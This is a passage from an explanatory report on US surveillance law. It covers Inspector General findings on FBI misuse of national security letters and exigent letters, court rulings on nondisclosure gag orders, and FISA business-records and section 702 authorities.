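After the 2007 report, FBI inspectors examined a random 10 percent of the national security investigations that field offices had open between 2003 and 2006. They found a possible violation rate of 9.43 percent, compared with 7.5 percent of the letters in the Inspector General's smaller sample. They counted at least 640 possible violations, which implies as many as 6,400 across the FBI over the four years. Agents had reported fewer than 2 percent of them at the time, according to the 2008 *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*.

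Even this count was probably too low. The Inspector General's staff went to the Baltimore, Miami and Washington offices, reviewed files in which the FBI's inspectors had found nothing wrong, and identified 15 more possible violations. The FBI's inspectors also could not find the records that companies had sent in response to a significant number of letters in the sample, so they could not tell whether those companies had sent too much.

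For 2006, FBI employees reported 84 possible violations, more than three times the number for the previous three years combined. The Inspector General attributed much of the increase to its own first review, which was under way that year, and to better training. In 52 cases, a company had sent something the FBI had not requested. FBI lawyers passed 34 cases to the Intelligence Oversight Board, and the Inspector General thought they should have passed on six more.

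The office also checked a random sample of 375 letters sent after March 2006, when a new law began requiring the FBI to certify a reason before forbidding a recipient to disclose the letter. The FBI had imposed secrecy in 97 percent of them. Seventeen of the approval memoranda did not adequately explain why secrecy was necessary.

FBI Director Robert Mueller blamed the failures partly on weak legal checks at headquarters, divisions that did not talk to each other, and middle managers who moved on before they took responsibility for a problem. The FBI accepted all 11 recommendations in the first report and all 17 in the second. It began building a new computer system for issuing and tracking letters, made training compulsory, and told agents to check a company's response before loading it into a database. It also set up a compliance office modeled on those in private companies. FBI Deputy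 Director John Pistole began asking field office heads in their performance reviews what they were doing to follow the rules.

Two problems from the first report were still unsolved in 2008. The lawyers who reviewed letters in field offices still worked for the officials who signed them. A privacy working group had proposed rules for keeping and using the records, but the Inspector General thought the proposal did too little to limit how long the FBI kept the records or how widely it shared them. The department withdrew the proposal.

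### Telephone company staff inside the FBI

In an exigent letter, the FBI informally asked a telephone company for records immediately and promised legal process later. The 2007 report mentions at least 739 of these letters. The office's third report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of Exigent Letters* (2010), examined how the practice grew and who was responsible. Investigators interviewed more than 100 people, including 31 of the 32 current or former employees who had signed the letters.

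The practice began in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A telephone company placed a fraud analyst in the FBI's New York office to help trace the hijackers' calls. Several federal prosecutors in the same office could quickly provide a grand jury subpoena, so at first the analyst released records only after receiving one. After the prosecutors left, agents started giving the analyst placeholder letters promising that a subpoena would follow.

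In 2003 several of the employees involved moved to Washington to help set up the Communications Analysis Unit, which studied telephone records for the FBI's counterterrorism investigators, and they brought the form letter with them. The FBI signed contracts with three telephone companies, whose names remain classified. Employees from these companies moved into the unit's office with computers that could search their companies' records. They had FBI email accounts, went to the unit's meetings and joined its staff for drinks, and one of them kept a folder called "TEAM USA."

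The unit existed to support investigations, and nobody in it had authority to sign an NSL. Its staff nevertheless signed at least 722 exigent letters between March 2003 and November 2006, asking for records on more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Only 77 of the letters gave a range of dates. Most claimed "exigent circumstances" and claimed that the FBI had already sent requests for subpoenas to a U.S. Attorney's Office.

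Some of the requests were urgent, but many were not, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena. For the 2007 report, investigators drew a random sample of 88 letters and examined the documents behind the first 25. They couldn't confirm that the FBI had sent a subpoena request to a prosecutor before giving the company the letter in any of those 25 cases. The 2010 *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* describes how the practice became so routine that telephone company employees sometimes wrote the letters themselves and gave them to FBI staff to sign.

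The FBI often asked for records without issuing a letter. Staff requested records on at least 3,500 phone numbers by email, by telephone, in person or on post-it notes. They also asked for "sneak peeks," in which a company employee looked up a number and described the records, or invited an agent to read the screen. A senior counterterrorism official compared the arrangement to "having the ATM in your living room." Some sneak peeks were for investigations of fugitives or of leaks to the press, in which nobody's life was in danger.

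The companies also told the FBI about activity on about 40 "hot" numbers, although the FBI had served no legal process for them. Through "community of interest" requests, the FBI could also obtain records for numbers whose relevance it had not consistently assessed. Much of the description of this practice remains classified. Investigators found such requests in at least 52 exigent letters, more than 250 NSLs and 350 grand jury subpoenas, so using proper legal process did not always ensure that the FBI had assessed the numbers' relevance.

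The Stored Communications Act lets a company hand over records voluntarily in an emergency, and the FBI later argued that this exception covered the exigent letters. The Inspector General rejected the argument. Senior officials in the unit and FBI lawyers had said that they were not relying on the exception at the time, and the FBI had sent many of the letters when there was no emergency. For most of the period, the exception also required the company to believe that there was immediate danger, and a company that received only a standard phrase about exigent circumstances had little basis for that belief.

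### Letters to cover the past

FBI lawyers learned about the exigent letters in late 2004. They advised the unit to use them only in real emergencies and to follow up promptly with NSLs, but they did not stop the practice. The unit could not always issue the NSLs, because a valid NSL needs an open investigation and sometimes there wasn't one. It asked field offices to open investigations to which it could attach the NSLs, occasionally without mentioning that it already had the records. Field offices often refused. By 2006 the FBI had a large backlog of records for which it had never provided the promised legal process.

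Starting in May 2006, officials in the Counterterrorism Division tried to clear the backlog with 11 "blanket" NSLs, each listing many telephone numbers. Eight of them covered more than 1,500 numbers. None disclosed that the FBI already had the records, in some cases for over three years. Several lacked certifications that the statute required, and the first three included many numbers unrelated to national security investigations. Fine explained that even a flawless letter would not have helped, because the statute does not allow the FBI to issue legal process retroactively. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, when a lawyer at headquarters asked about one blanket letter in November 2006, a supervisor in the unit sent her copies of others.

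The informal requests led to other violations. In three leak investigations, the FBI sought reporters' telephone records without the Attorney General's approval, which federal regulations required, and in two of them it received records or details of calls. It loaded one set into a database, where the records stayed for more than three years until the Inspector General's staff discovered how the FBI had obtained them. The FBI also improperly used administrative subpoenas to get telephone records while searching for a fugitive. In sworn statements to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, FBI employees said some information had come from NSLs when it had come from exigent letters or spoken requests. Investigators found five such misstatements in the 37 applications they examined. The Justice Department concluded they were not material to the court's decisions.

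In 2007 Fine told Congress that his staff had not found agents intentionally misusing NSLs or seeking information they knew they could not have. He blamed carelessness, confusion and poor training and supervision. That explanation fits the exigent letters less well than it fits mistyped numbers, because employees signed the letters knowing that, contrary to what they stated, nobody had requested a subpoena. When investigators asked why, some said that they had inherited the practice, others that they thought somebody else had approved the letters, and others that the telephone companies accepted them. These answers suggest that the employees did not think they were breaking the law.

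Justice Department prosecutors reviewed the evidence and declined to charge anyone. The Inspector General held every level of the FBI partly responsible, from the most senior officials to the analysts who signed the requests. Willie Hulon, who ran the Counterterrorism Division for part of the period, told the Inspector General's office that he had "assumed that we were using the NSL legal process."

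After the 2007 report, the FBI banned exigent letters, and by early 2008 the telephone company employees had left its offices. The FBI then reviewed the telephone numbers listed in the exigent and blanket letters to decide which records it could lawfully keep, and deleted the records for nearly 20 percent of the numbers.

After reading a draft of the 2010 report, the FBI argued for the first time that it could have obtained certain telephone records in national security investigations without legal process or an emergency, if the companies were willing. The Office of Legal Counsel agreed that this was possible in some circumstances. The FBI had never relied on this authority when it requested the records, and it said it had no current plans to use it fully. Fine still urged Congress to examine the opinion closely, because the authority had none of the oversight provisions that Congress had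 attached to NSLs.

### What had improved by 2014

The Inspector General's fourth report, *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2014), covers 2007 to 2009. Investigators interviewed over 75 people, examined more than 15,000 documents and checked letters from the FBI's Boston and San Francisco offices. The FBI and the department had fully carried out 31 of the 41 recommendations in the three earlier reports. The other ten needed more work or more information, and the Inspector General made ten new recommendations.

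The Inspector General found that the FBI was following the rules substantially better, largely because of its new computer system. The system fills in some fields automatically, offers menus in place of blank boxes, and routes each letter through the required legal and supervisory reviews, so agents can no longer forget to send one to the office's lawyer. The FBI was still occasionally collecting an unrelated person's records because an agent had typed the wrong telephone number.

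FBI employees reported 398 possible violations to headquarters in 2008 and 2009, compared with 84 in 2006. The number may have risen mostly because agents had learned to notice and report violations. Before 2007, they had failed to report almost all of the violations that inspectors later found. FBI lawyers took a long time to decide which cases were real violations.

The FBI made significantly fewer NSL requests from 2007 to 2009 than in the preceding years. A few employees said agents had switched to other methods where they could because NSLs now attracted so much scrutiny. The number of requests returned to its usual level in 2010 and 2011.

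Some of the remaining problems came from the statute's wording. The Inspector General could not tell whether the law allowed everything that companies sent as "toll billing records", and some companies also sent customers' Social Security numbers and dates of birth. The FBI was also asking for records "associated with" a target's account. These could belong to a relative or business partner, but the FBI did not first decide whether that person's records were relevant. In 2009 some internet companies began to refuse requests for email transactional records, which FBI staff said had significantly reduced the value of the letters. The dispute that reached the Senate in 2016 began partly because companies were reading the statute more closely.

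The Inspector General did not always get full cooperation. At the San Francisco office, FBI staff would not let investigators see 12 credit reports, saying that a credit-reporting law forbade it. The investigators saw them only on the last day of their visit, after the Deputy Attorney General intervened. In its summary of the 2014 report, the Inspector General's office disputes some of the FBI's redactions. One recommendation that remained open appears to concern the FBI's new legal argument about voluntary disclosure, but too little of the passage is legible for outsiders to tell what the FBI decided to do.

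### Did the letters help?

The FBI replied to the first report on the day it appeared. Its *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) called the NSL "an indispensable investigative tool." Agents had described the letters to the Inspector General in similar terms, including "our bread and butter." They used the letters to link suspects with each other, gather the facts needed for a surveillance order, and close investigations of people who turned out to be harmless.

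The reports contain some support for this. In one case, subscriber records from NSLs helped the FBI obtain surveillance orders, and prosecutors later convicted several people of conspiracy and supporting terrorists. In another, letters helped establish a suspect's role in sending sensitive military technology abroad. But most of the evidence comes from the opinions of people who used NSLs. The FBI didn't label information that came from the letters, so nobody could count how often it contributed to a prosecution. About half of the field offices referred at least one terrorism suspect for possible prosecution between 2003 and 2005, and the most common charges were fraud, immigration offenses and money laundering. None of the offices could say what share of these referrals involved an NSL.

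The Inspector General accepted that the letters were important. He also pointed out that in most of the cases his staff examined, the FBI could have obtained the same information lawfully if it had followed the rules. Most of the errors therefore probably did not expose records the FBI had no right to see, and following the rules would have required little from investigators except time.

### Why the errors stayed hidden

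A court keeps a copy of an application for a section 2703(d) order, but normally only the FBI and the company that receives an NSL have a record of it, and the company can't see the investigation. The errors were therefore found only when somebody compared the FBI's own documents: the approval memorandum, the signed letter and the records the company sent back.

At least one of these was often missing. Three of the four offices in the first review had kept no signed copies of their letters, so the investigators could not fully check whether an authorized official had signed them. The exigent letters had no approval memoranda, and the FBI had relied on the telephone companies to track whether it ever sent the promised legal process. The Inspector General had to serve administrative subpoenas on the three companies to obtain copies of the FBI's letters.

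The field offices' lawyers were not a reliable check either. One of them informally asked 22 chief lawyers whether they would approve a particular request, and some said they would for reasons unrelated to its merits. The results worried senior lawyers at headquarters.

A judge would have asked which investigation each request belonged to, and for many of the exigent letters the FBI had no answer. Other errors would have got past a judge. A judge would not have noticed a mistyped number, and could not have stopped a company from sending too much, because that happens after the request is approved. Judges also depend on what officials tell them, as the false statements to the surveillance court show.

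The Inspector General's report of December 2024 covers leak investigations during the first Trump administration. Justice Department prosecutors looking for the sources of leaked classified information used subpoenas and court orders to obtain communication records of two members of Congress, 43 congressional staff members and eight reporters. These formal demands were much better documented than the requests made on post-it notes. Many of the staff members came under scrutiny largely because they had seen classified information, as part of their jobs, shortly before it appeared in the press. At the time, no department policy required senior officials to approve demands for the records of people in Congress. The department did have such a policy for journalists, but officials did not follow all of it, as had also happened when the FBI took reporters' telephone records in the 2000s.

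## When can a firm be forbidden to disclose a demand?

A firm is usually free to tell customers about a demand, and the First Amendment protects that freedom. A nondisclosure requirement, or gag, is an exception. The FBI nearly always forbade companies to mention a national security letter (NSL), so a company that noticed something wrong with one could rarely say so in public.

The FBI can gag the recipient of a national security letter by certifying that disclosure may cause harm. The government must persuade a judge under section 2705(b) of the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to gag a provider that receives a subpoena, order or warrant under the SCA. Many agencies instead print a request for silence on the subpoena.

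| | NSL with a gag | SCA demand with a section 2705(b) order | Administrative subpoena that asks for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A senior FBI official | A judge | The agency, with no power to compel silence |
| Required showing | Disclosure *may* cause one of four harms | Reason to believe disclosure *will* cause one of five harms | None |
| Duration | Until the FBI or a court ends it | As long as the judge considers appropriate | No binding period |
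| How the firm can contest it | Ask the FBI to go to court, or petition a court itself | Ask the court to vacate or modify the order | No challenge needed, since the firm may ignore it |

### Requests with no legal force

On September 1, 2026, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Pramila Jayapal, both Democrats, complained about these printed requests to the Chief Justice and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Wyden and Jayapal (2026) described the requests as a decades-old way of getting recipients to stay silent without asking a judge.

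For over a decade, the Drug Enforcement Administration has asked pharmacies, doctors and telephone companies to keep its subpoenas secret "for an indefinite time period." The document containing this request also warns that failure to comply with the subpoena can lead to court proceedings. A court would enforce only the demand for records, but a pharmacist could easily think the warning applies to the request for secrecy too.

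ICE prints similar language on its blank subpoena forms, before anyone knows whether a case needs secrecy. On July 8, 2025, it sent Harvard three subpoenas about international students and asked the university not to disclose them. DHS announced the subpoenas in a press release the next day.

Federal prosecutors have done the same with grand jury subpoenas. In a 1987 case about a travel agent, the government admitted that it used a standard letter "all over the country" directing recipients to stay silent for 90 days. A federal appeals court discouraged the practice in 2011. In 2015, Judge Raymond Dearie found that prosecutors in Brooklyn were still using mandatory wording. He rejected their explanation that it was inadvertent and warned of severe remedies if it continued. By 2025 that office had changed its wording to a request, but it is unclear whether other offices have.

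A firm that receives a demand may disclose it unless a court order or a statute requires secrecy. A few statutes do. For example, bank employees may not tell customers about certain grand jury subpoenas.

Many firms keep quiet anyway. Wyden and Jayapal say that large technology companies sometimes ignore the requests for secrecy, but that AT&T and CVS have cited them to Congress to explain why they did not notify customers. The lawmakers attribute this to fear of retaliation by regulators. That is plausible for a telephone company or a pharmacy chain, but silence also costs less than writing to every affected customer, and the firm can use the printed request as an excuse.

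They asked GAO to audit how the Justice Department and DHS use this language. They also asked the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, to state on its standard grand jury and trial subpoena forms that recipients may disclose the subpoena. New court forms would not affect administrative subpoenas, because agencies write those themselves.

An agency with a real need for secrecy can often get it lawfully. Section 2705(b) covers subpoenas to communication and cloud providers, so DHS could ask a judge to bar Google from telling a customer about a subpoena if it had reason to believe that the disclosure would seriously harm an investigation. DHS would find it much harder to justify secrecy for a demand about a critic's email.

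### What the FBI certifies

The FBI can impose a gag without a judge's approval. Under section 2709(c), a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or physical safety, or interfere with diplomatic relations or with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. In Denver, the Special Agent in Charge who signs the letter about the satellite engineer's contact can also certify the gag.

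The telephone company may then discuss the letter only with its lawyer, the employees it needs to find the records, and anyone else the FBI approves. The gag also binds them. The company cannot warn the subscriber or tell a reporter that it has received an NSL.

Section 2709 sets no penalty for disclosing a demand. The government has to ask a court to enforce the gag, and a company that disobeys the court faces punishment for contempt. A separate statute makes it a crime to knowingly break a gag in order to obstruct an investigation.

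### How recipients won a right to review

Until 2006 the law banned every recipient of a national security letter (NSL) from ever disclosing it, whether or not disclosure would do harm. In 2004 the FBI sent an NSL to Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small web-hosting firm in New York. He sued under the name John Doe.

In *Doe v. Ashcroft* (2004), Judge Victor Marrero held that the permanent ban on disclosure was an unconstitutional prior restraint, which is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts are more suspicious of such orders than of punishment afterward. Marrero barred the FBI from issuing national security letters to communication companies or enforcing the gags, but put his ruling on hold while the government appealed.

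Congress changed the law before the appeals court could rule. From 2006 the FBI had to certify a risk of harm to impose a gag, and the recipient could ask a court to lift it. But a judge could lift the gag only after finding "no reason to believe" that disclosure might cause harm. If a senior official certified a danger to national security or diplomatic relations, the judge had to treat that certification as conclusive unless the official had acted in bad faith. Marrero struck down the new version in 2007.

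On appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, the government compared the gag to grand jury secrecy. It also argued that a recipient knows about an NSL only from taking part in the government's investigation. Judge Newman (2008) rejected both points in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*. He reasoned that grand juries need secrecy because of the way they work, whereas an NSL may or may not need it, and that a company takes part in the investigation only because the FBI sends it a letter.

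Newman didn't fully accept Merrill's position either. He reasoned that a gag covers a narrow piece of information and falls on companies that do not usually want to speak about it, unlike the film exhibitors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). In that case, the Supreme Court set three conditions for film censorship: any ban before a court ruling must be brief, the court must decide promptly, and the censor must start the case and prove it.

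The government objected that going to court over every letter would be a heavy burden. Newman suggested that the government go to court only when a recipient objected to the gag. The recipient would have perhaps ten days to give notice, the government 30 days to file, and the court 60 days to rule. Since no more than three recipients seemed to have challenged a gag by then, the burden would be slight. He also cited the Inspector General's findings about NSLs as evidence that the risk of FBI error was large enough to justify review.

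The court ruled that gags could be upheld only with such a procedure, and that the government had to show a good reason to expect harm. It also struck down the rule that made officials' certifications conclusive, saying the rule would "reduce strict scrutiny to no scrutiny" in nearly every case. The Department of Justice did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision.

Merrill could not reveal everything in his letter until December 2015, 11 years after he received it, according to Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed* (2015).

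Congress put most of Newman's procedure into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. Under 18 U.S.C. 3511, a recipient can tell the government that it wants a court to review the gag, and the government must then apply to a court within 30 days. The government must give specific facts to support its claim of harm, though the judge may have to read them without showing them to the company. The recipient can also petition a court directly. Congress did not adopt the 60-day limit for the court's decision and said only that judges "should rule expeditiously." The gag stays in force until they rule.

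### The First Amendment argument after 2015

The mobile phone company CREDO and the internet company Cloudflare challenged gags on national security letters they had received between 2011 and 2013. They argued that the law suppressed speech on a single topic and kept them out of the public debate about surveillance. They said the FBI had no need to stop a company with millions of customers from disclosing that it had received one letter, since no suspect could tell whom the letter concerned. They also objected that a gag could last indefinitely. Cloudflare stressed that no court examines the FBI's claims before the gag takes effect.

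The government's strongest argument is that a foreign agent who learns that the FBI has asked for their call records can change phones, warn others or leave the country, and a later court victory cannot undo that. The government also argued that the law now gave recipients an easy way to get a gag reviewed.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2017 and reissued its opinion with small changes in 2022. Judge Ikuta (2022), in *In re National Security Letter*, agreed with the companies that the law restricts speech because of its content. Such a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test known as strict scrutiny. The companies accepted that national security is such an interest, so the court had to decide whether the gags were narrow enough.

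Ikuta reasoned that the FBI must consider each recipient individually. If a company is so large that admitting it received one letter would do no harm, the FBI cannot properly certify that harm would result. The FBI must also review gags at certain points, and a judge who hears a challenge can order further reviews. The court did not decide whether *Freedman* applied, because it found that the 2015 law met all three *Freedman* conditions.

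Chief Judge Mary Murguia agreed with the result but wrote separately that she considered the gag a prior restraint, which a court must presume unconstitutional until the government justifies it. Ikuta had compared NSL gags to ordinary confidentiality rules, such as those for evidence exchanged before trial. A court that followed this comparison might require less justification from the government.

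The ruling depends heavily on officials judging each case individually. That is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's finding that 97 percent of the letters in one sample carried gags, though the FBI sent those letters before the 2015 reforms. CREDO's case shows that judicial review can work when a company asks for it. The trial judge lifted the gags on two of its letters because the government had not justified them adequately, and the government dropped its appeal on that point.

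In May 2022 the Ninth Circuit considered the case of a provider that had received three national security letters in 2011 and did not object until 2018. The provider accepted that secrecy was still necessary but wanted the court to schedule regular reviews. Judge Hurwitz (2022), in *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal*, held that the Constitution does not require a schedule in every case, because the provider can demand a new review at any time by sending a short request. The provider argued that asking repeatedly is more work than asking once. A company with hundreds of old nondisclosure requirements has little commercial reason to keep requesting reviews, and the seven-year wait in this case suggests that easy access to a court does not guarantee frequent review.

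### How NSL gags end

The FBI adopted rules for reviewing gags in November 2015. Under its *Termination Procedures for National Security Letter Nondisclosure Requirement*, a gag ends when the investigation closes or three years after the full investigation begins, unless the FBI finds that disclosure could still cause one of the four harms.

The FBI's case management system alerts the agent when a gag is due for review. The agent must consider each letter separately and justify the decision in writing. A supervisor, an FBI lawyer and more senior officials then review that decision. The whole process must finish within 30 days. If the gag ends, the FBI notifies the company.

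The procedures leave several gaps. If the FBI keeps a gag when it closes an investigation, it never has to review that gag again. If an investigation stays open for 20 years, no review is due between year three and year 20. Gags from investigations that closed before the procedures took effect in February 2016 get no review. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the procedures did not fully solve the problem of how long gags last, and relied on judges to address what remained.

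Few gags are lifted after FBI review. The digital rights group EFF, which represented CREDO and Cloudflare, sued the FBI for its records and found that the bureau had reviewed 11,874 gags between February 2016 and September 2017 and lifted 760 of them, or 6.4 percent. EFF concluded that the review procedures are ineffective and that most gags are permanent in practice.

The low figure is good evidence that the FBI rarely lifts gags voluntarily, but it does not show how many gags are permanent. The data combine reviews at the three-year mark with reviews at the end of an investigation. If an investigation is still open after three years, the agent often has an obvious reason to keep it secret from its subject, and the FBI will review the gag again when the case closes. The figures also cover only the first 20 months.

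The FBI can lift part of a gag and keep the rest. After closing the investigation behind CREDO's 2011 letter, the FBI let CREDO say that it had received an NSL and whether it had provided information, but not identify the customer. CREDO could therefore join the public debate, but the customer still could not learn about the letter. For one of Cloudflare's letters, the FBI let the company name the account.

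While a gag is in force, a company may publish only a range for the number of letters it has received. It may report once a year in ranges starting at 0 to 99, or twice a year in wider ranges starting at 0 to 249, 0 to 499 or 0 to 999. CREDO and Cloudflare complained that, because the lowest range always includes zero, recipients must suggest they might have received none. The Ninth Circuit declined to second-guess the ranges Congress chose.

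### Gags from a judge

Section 2705(b) of the SCA lets the government ask a court to forbid a provider from telling anyone about a subpoena, order or warrant. The court must find reason to believe that disclosure will endanger someone's safety, lead to flight from prosecution, destruction of evidence or intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation or unduly delay a trial.

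In the sailing club case, a preservation letter already protects the storage company's copy of the treasurer's files. A prosecutor could still argue that the treasurer would shred the paper receipts at home after hearing about the subpoena. That is a specific reason for a gag order, and it no longer applies once police have searched the house.

The statute doesn't require a gag to have an end date. A federal court in California confirmed this when Adobe challenged an open-ended order in 2017, although it granted part of Adobe's request. eWeek reported that Microsoft had received 2,576 gag orders in 18 months, and that 1,752 of them (68 percent) had no end date.

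Microsoft sued the Justice Department in April 2016, arguing that section 2705(b) violated its right to speak and its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. In February 2017 Judge James Robart allowed the free speech claim to proceed. According to Fenwick's *Federal Gag Orders Likely to Change*, he compared open-ended orders to permanent injunctions against speech and noted that they continued to silence Microsoft after the need for secrecy had passed. He dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim because Microsoft could not assert its customers' rights for them.

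In October 2017, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein issued the Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2705(b)*. It requires prosecutors to assess the need for secrecy in each case and to seek orders that last only as long as necessary. Microsoft then dropped its suit, so the case never produced a final ruling.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) pointed out that the policy still lets prosecutors delay notice for a year, and for longer or even indefinitely in "extraordinary circumstances," although news reports described it as the end of indefinite gags. The Department of Justice's *Supplemental Policy Regarding Applications for Protective Orders* later required a supervisor's written approval when the target probably already knows about the investigation, and for some extensions. These rules bind only the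 department's lawyers and agents, not state prosecutors, and the department can change them without asking Congress.

Congress itself has not limited how long these gag orders can last. In 2022 and again in 2023, the House passed the NDO Fairness Act, which would have capped their length and required more detailed findings, but it did not become law. As of August 15, 2026, the U.S. Code still allowed a gag "for such period as the court deems appropriate."

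### A gag for subpoenas that did not yet exist

In December 2023, federal prosecutors in Washington asked a magistrate judge for a gag order they could attach to any subpoena for user records in one investigation over the next year, regardless of which company received the subpoena or whose account it concerned. The judge granted it the same day. Before attaching the order to a subpoena, prosecutors only had to decide for themselves that disclosure would cause harm.

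The following month, they attached the gag order to a grand jury subpoena to X, the social media company, for records about two users. X asked the district court to cancel the gag order and lost. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision in *In re Sealed Case* (2025).

The statute requires "the court" to find that disclosure will cause harm. The magistrate judge explained her findings in two lines, and Judge Bradley Garcia wrote that she seemed to have "outsourced" the decision to the government. She could not have known whose records prosecutors would seek ten months later, or whether that person would already be in custody and unable to flee. A subpoena might concern someone with only a minor connection to the crime and no reason to destroy evidence.

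The ruling is narrow. A judge may still issue one order covering several existing subpoenas after considering them all. The court was skeptical of any order this broad that covers future subpoenas, but did not rule out a more limited one. It also did not decide X's First Amendment claim, or whether the district court should have relied on evidence that X was not allowed to see.

The government had withdrawn the gag a month after X filed its opening brief on appeal, much as DHS withdraws subpoenas when somebody challenges them. This time the case continued, because courts can decide a dispute that has ended if it was too short to litigate fully and is likely to happen again to the same party. X receives thousands of demands a year, and the government admitted that it would probably seek such orders again. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) expects the decision to make it easier for providers to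 challenge broad gags even after the gags have ended. A single customer would find it harder to show that they were likely to face the same dispute again.

Challenging a gag order doesn't give a provider more time to produce the records. Twitter received a search warrant for Donald Trump's account along with a gag order, and withheld the data while it contested the gag. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Pan (2023), upheld both the gag and a $350,000 contempt penalty. A provider may therefore win the right to warn its customer only after the government has the customer's data.

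### What a customer loses

Jon Doe, the retiree who emailed a DHS lawyer, could fight the subpoena for his Google records because Google told him about it. If Google had stayed silent because of a gag or a nonbinding request, DHS would probably have received the records without a judge seeing the case. Even after DHS withdrew the subpoena, Doe told the court that he did not know whether other demands for his data were outstanding, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*. He could not check, because any company that had received one might be under a gag.

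The provider is poorly placed to challenge a search on the customer's behalf. It can argue that a gag violates its own right to speak, but under Robart's ruling it may be unable to argue that the search violates the customer's rights. According to MediaPost, he acknowledged that some customers "may never know" about a search they could have challenged. The provider may also not know the most important facts, such as that an account's owner is a journalist whose files would identify a confidential source.

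When a gag ends, the provider may tell the customer but usually does not have to. Someone facing criminal charges may find out from the prosecution's evidence, as Georgia Fort did. Someone the government never charges, such as the dentist whose number appeared in a suspect's call records, depends on the provider to keep track of the demand and notify them.

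## What can the government obtain through the foreign intelligence court?

The FBI can issue a national security letter (NSL) on its own authority, but the letter covers only a few kinds of record. To get more in a spying or terrorism case, the government usually has to go to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC). Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) after a Senate committee found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States because of their political views.

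The Chief Justice chooses the court's 11 judges from the federal district courts. They usually hear only the government's side, though they can appoint an outside expert to argue for privacy. A separate panel of three judges hears appeals.

The court originally approved wiretaps one target at a time, on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Two later powers matter more for records that firms hold. The government can use a business records order to make a firm produce documents the firm already has, and a section 702 directive to make a communications or cloud firm help collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

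### Section 215 and the bulk telephone program

In 1998, Congress added business records orders to FISA, but they applied to only four kinds of business. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 removed that limit and let the FBI ask the court to order anyone to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence, terrorism or spying investigation.

From 2006 the court used section 215 on a much larger scale, ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed the numbers, times and durations of calls but not what anyone said. The government conceded that almost none of the calls had anything to do with terrorism. The court secretly accepted the government's argument that the whole collection was still relevant because the NSA could find a terrorist's unknown contacts only by searching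 a complete set.

NSA analysts could search for a number if they had reasonable suspicion that it was linked to a terrorist group. They could then look at the numbers it had been in contact with, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those in turn. If every number had 40 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would take in more than 65,000 numbers.

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in 2014 that it could not find a terrorism investigation in which the call-records program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorized the program. The judges reasoned that if every call record counted as relevant to an investigation, the relevance requirement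 would no longer limit what the government could collect.

Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act a month later. Under the Act, the telephone companies kept their records, and the government had to base each request on a specific search term, as the FBI must with an NSL. The NSA could still obtain the records of a suspect's contacts and of the people those contacts had called. In 2018, it obtained more than 434 million call records, including duplicates, under orders covering 11 targets.

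Under the new arrangement, some companies sent the NSA records that it had no authority to receive. In 2018 the agency began deleting everything it had collected under the 2015 law because it could not separate the lawful records from the others. It suspended the program the following year.

### What survived March 2020

Section 215 expired on March 15, 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. ODNI explains that two versions of the business records power now apply. The government can still use the broad Section 215 version for an investigation that began before that date, or for an offense that began or occurred before it. The 1998 version applies to everything else.

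That version covers common carriers (such as airlines and bus companies), hotels and other public lodging, physical storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms. Under it, relevance is no longer enough, and the government needs specific and articulable facts giving reason to believe that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent.

Suppose the satellite engineer in Denver started passing designs to a foreign intelligence service in 2025, and the FBI opened an investigation that year. With enough evidence that the engineer is a foreign agent, the FBI could get a court order for a motel bill, a car rental agreement or a self-storage contract. It could not use this power to get the engineer's bank statements, telephone bill or cloud account history. If the engineer had started passing designs in 2019, the FBI could ask for those records too.

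A cloud firm doesn't fit any of the four categories. The closest is "physical storage facility," which the 1998 law defined as a business that offers the public space for storing goods or materials, or related services. Digital files aren't goods or materials in the ordinary sense, and Congress limited the category to "physical" storage.

The government would have a better argument against a colocation data center, where customers install their own servers in rented racks. The servers are goods, and the operator provides space for them. But customers also pay for power, cooling and a network connection to run them, which is not what "storage" usually means. Even if the government won, the operator's records might contain little more than who rented each rack, how much electricity it used and who visited.

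No court appears to have ruled on this, and the government has had little reason to ask for a ruling. ODNI counted 17 business records orders from 2023 to 2025. All of them relied on the exception for older investigations and offenses, and ODNI identified none under the 1998 version. That exception will become less useful as old cases close, but an investigation of a terrorist network or a foreign intelligence service can last for decades.

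### Whom the government may target under section 702

By the early 2000s, many foreigners were using American email and telephone companies, so the government could often obtain their messages with a US court order. The George W. Bush administration complained that getting an order for each person took too many resources and left gaps in intelligence. Congress responded with a temporary law in 2007 and section 702 in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

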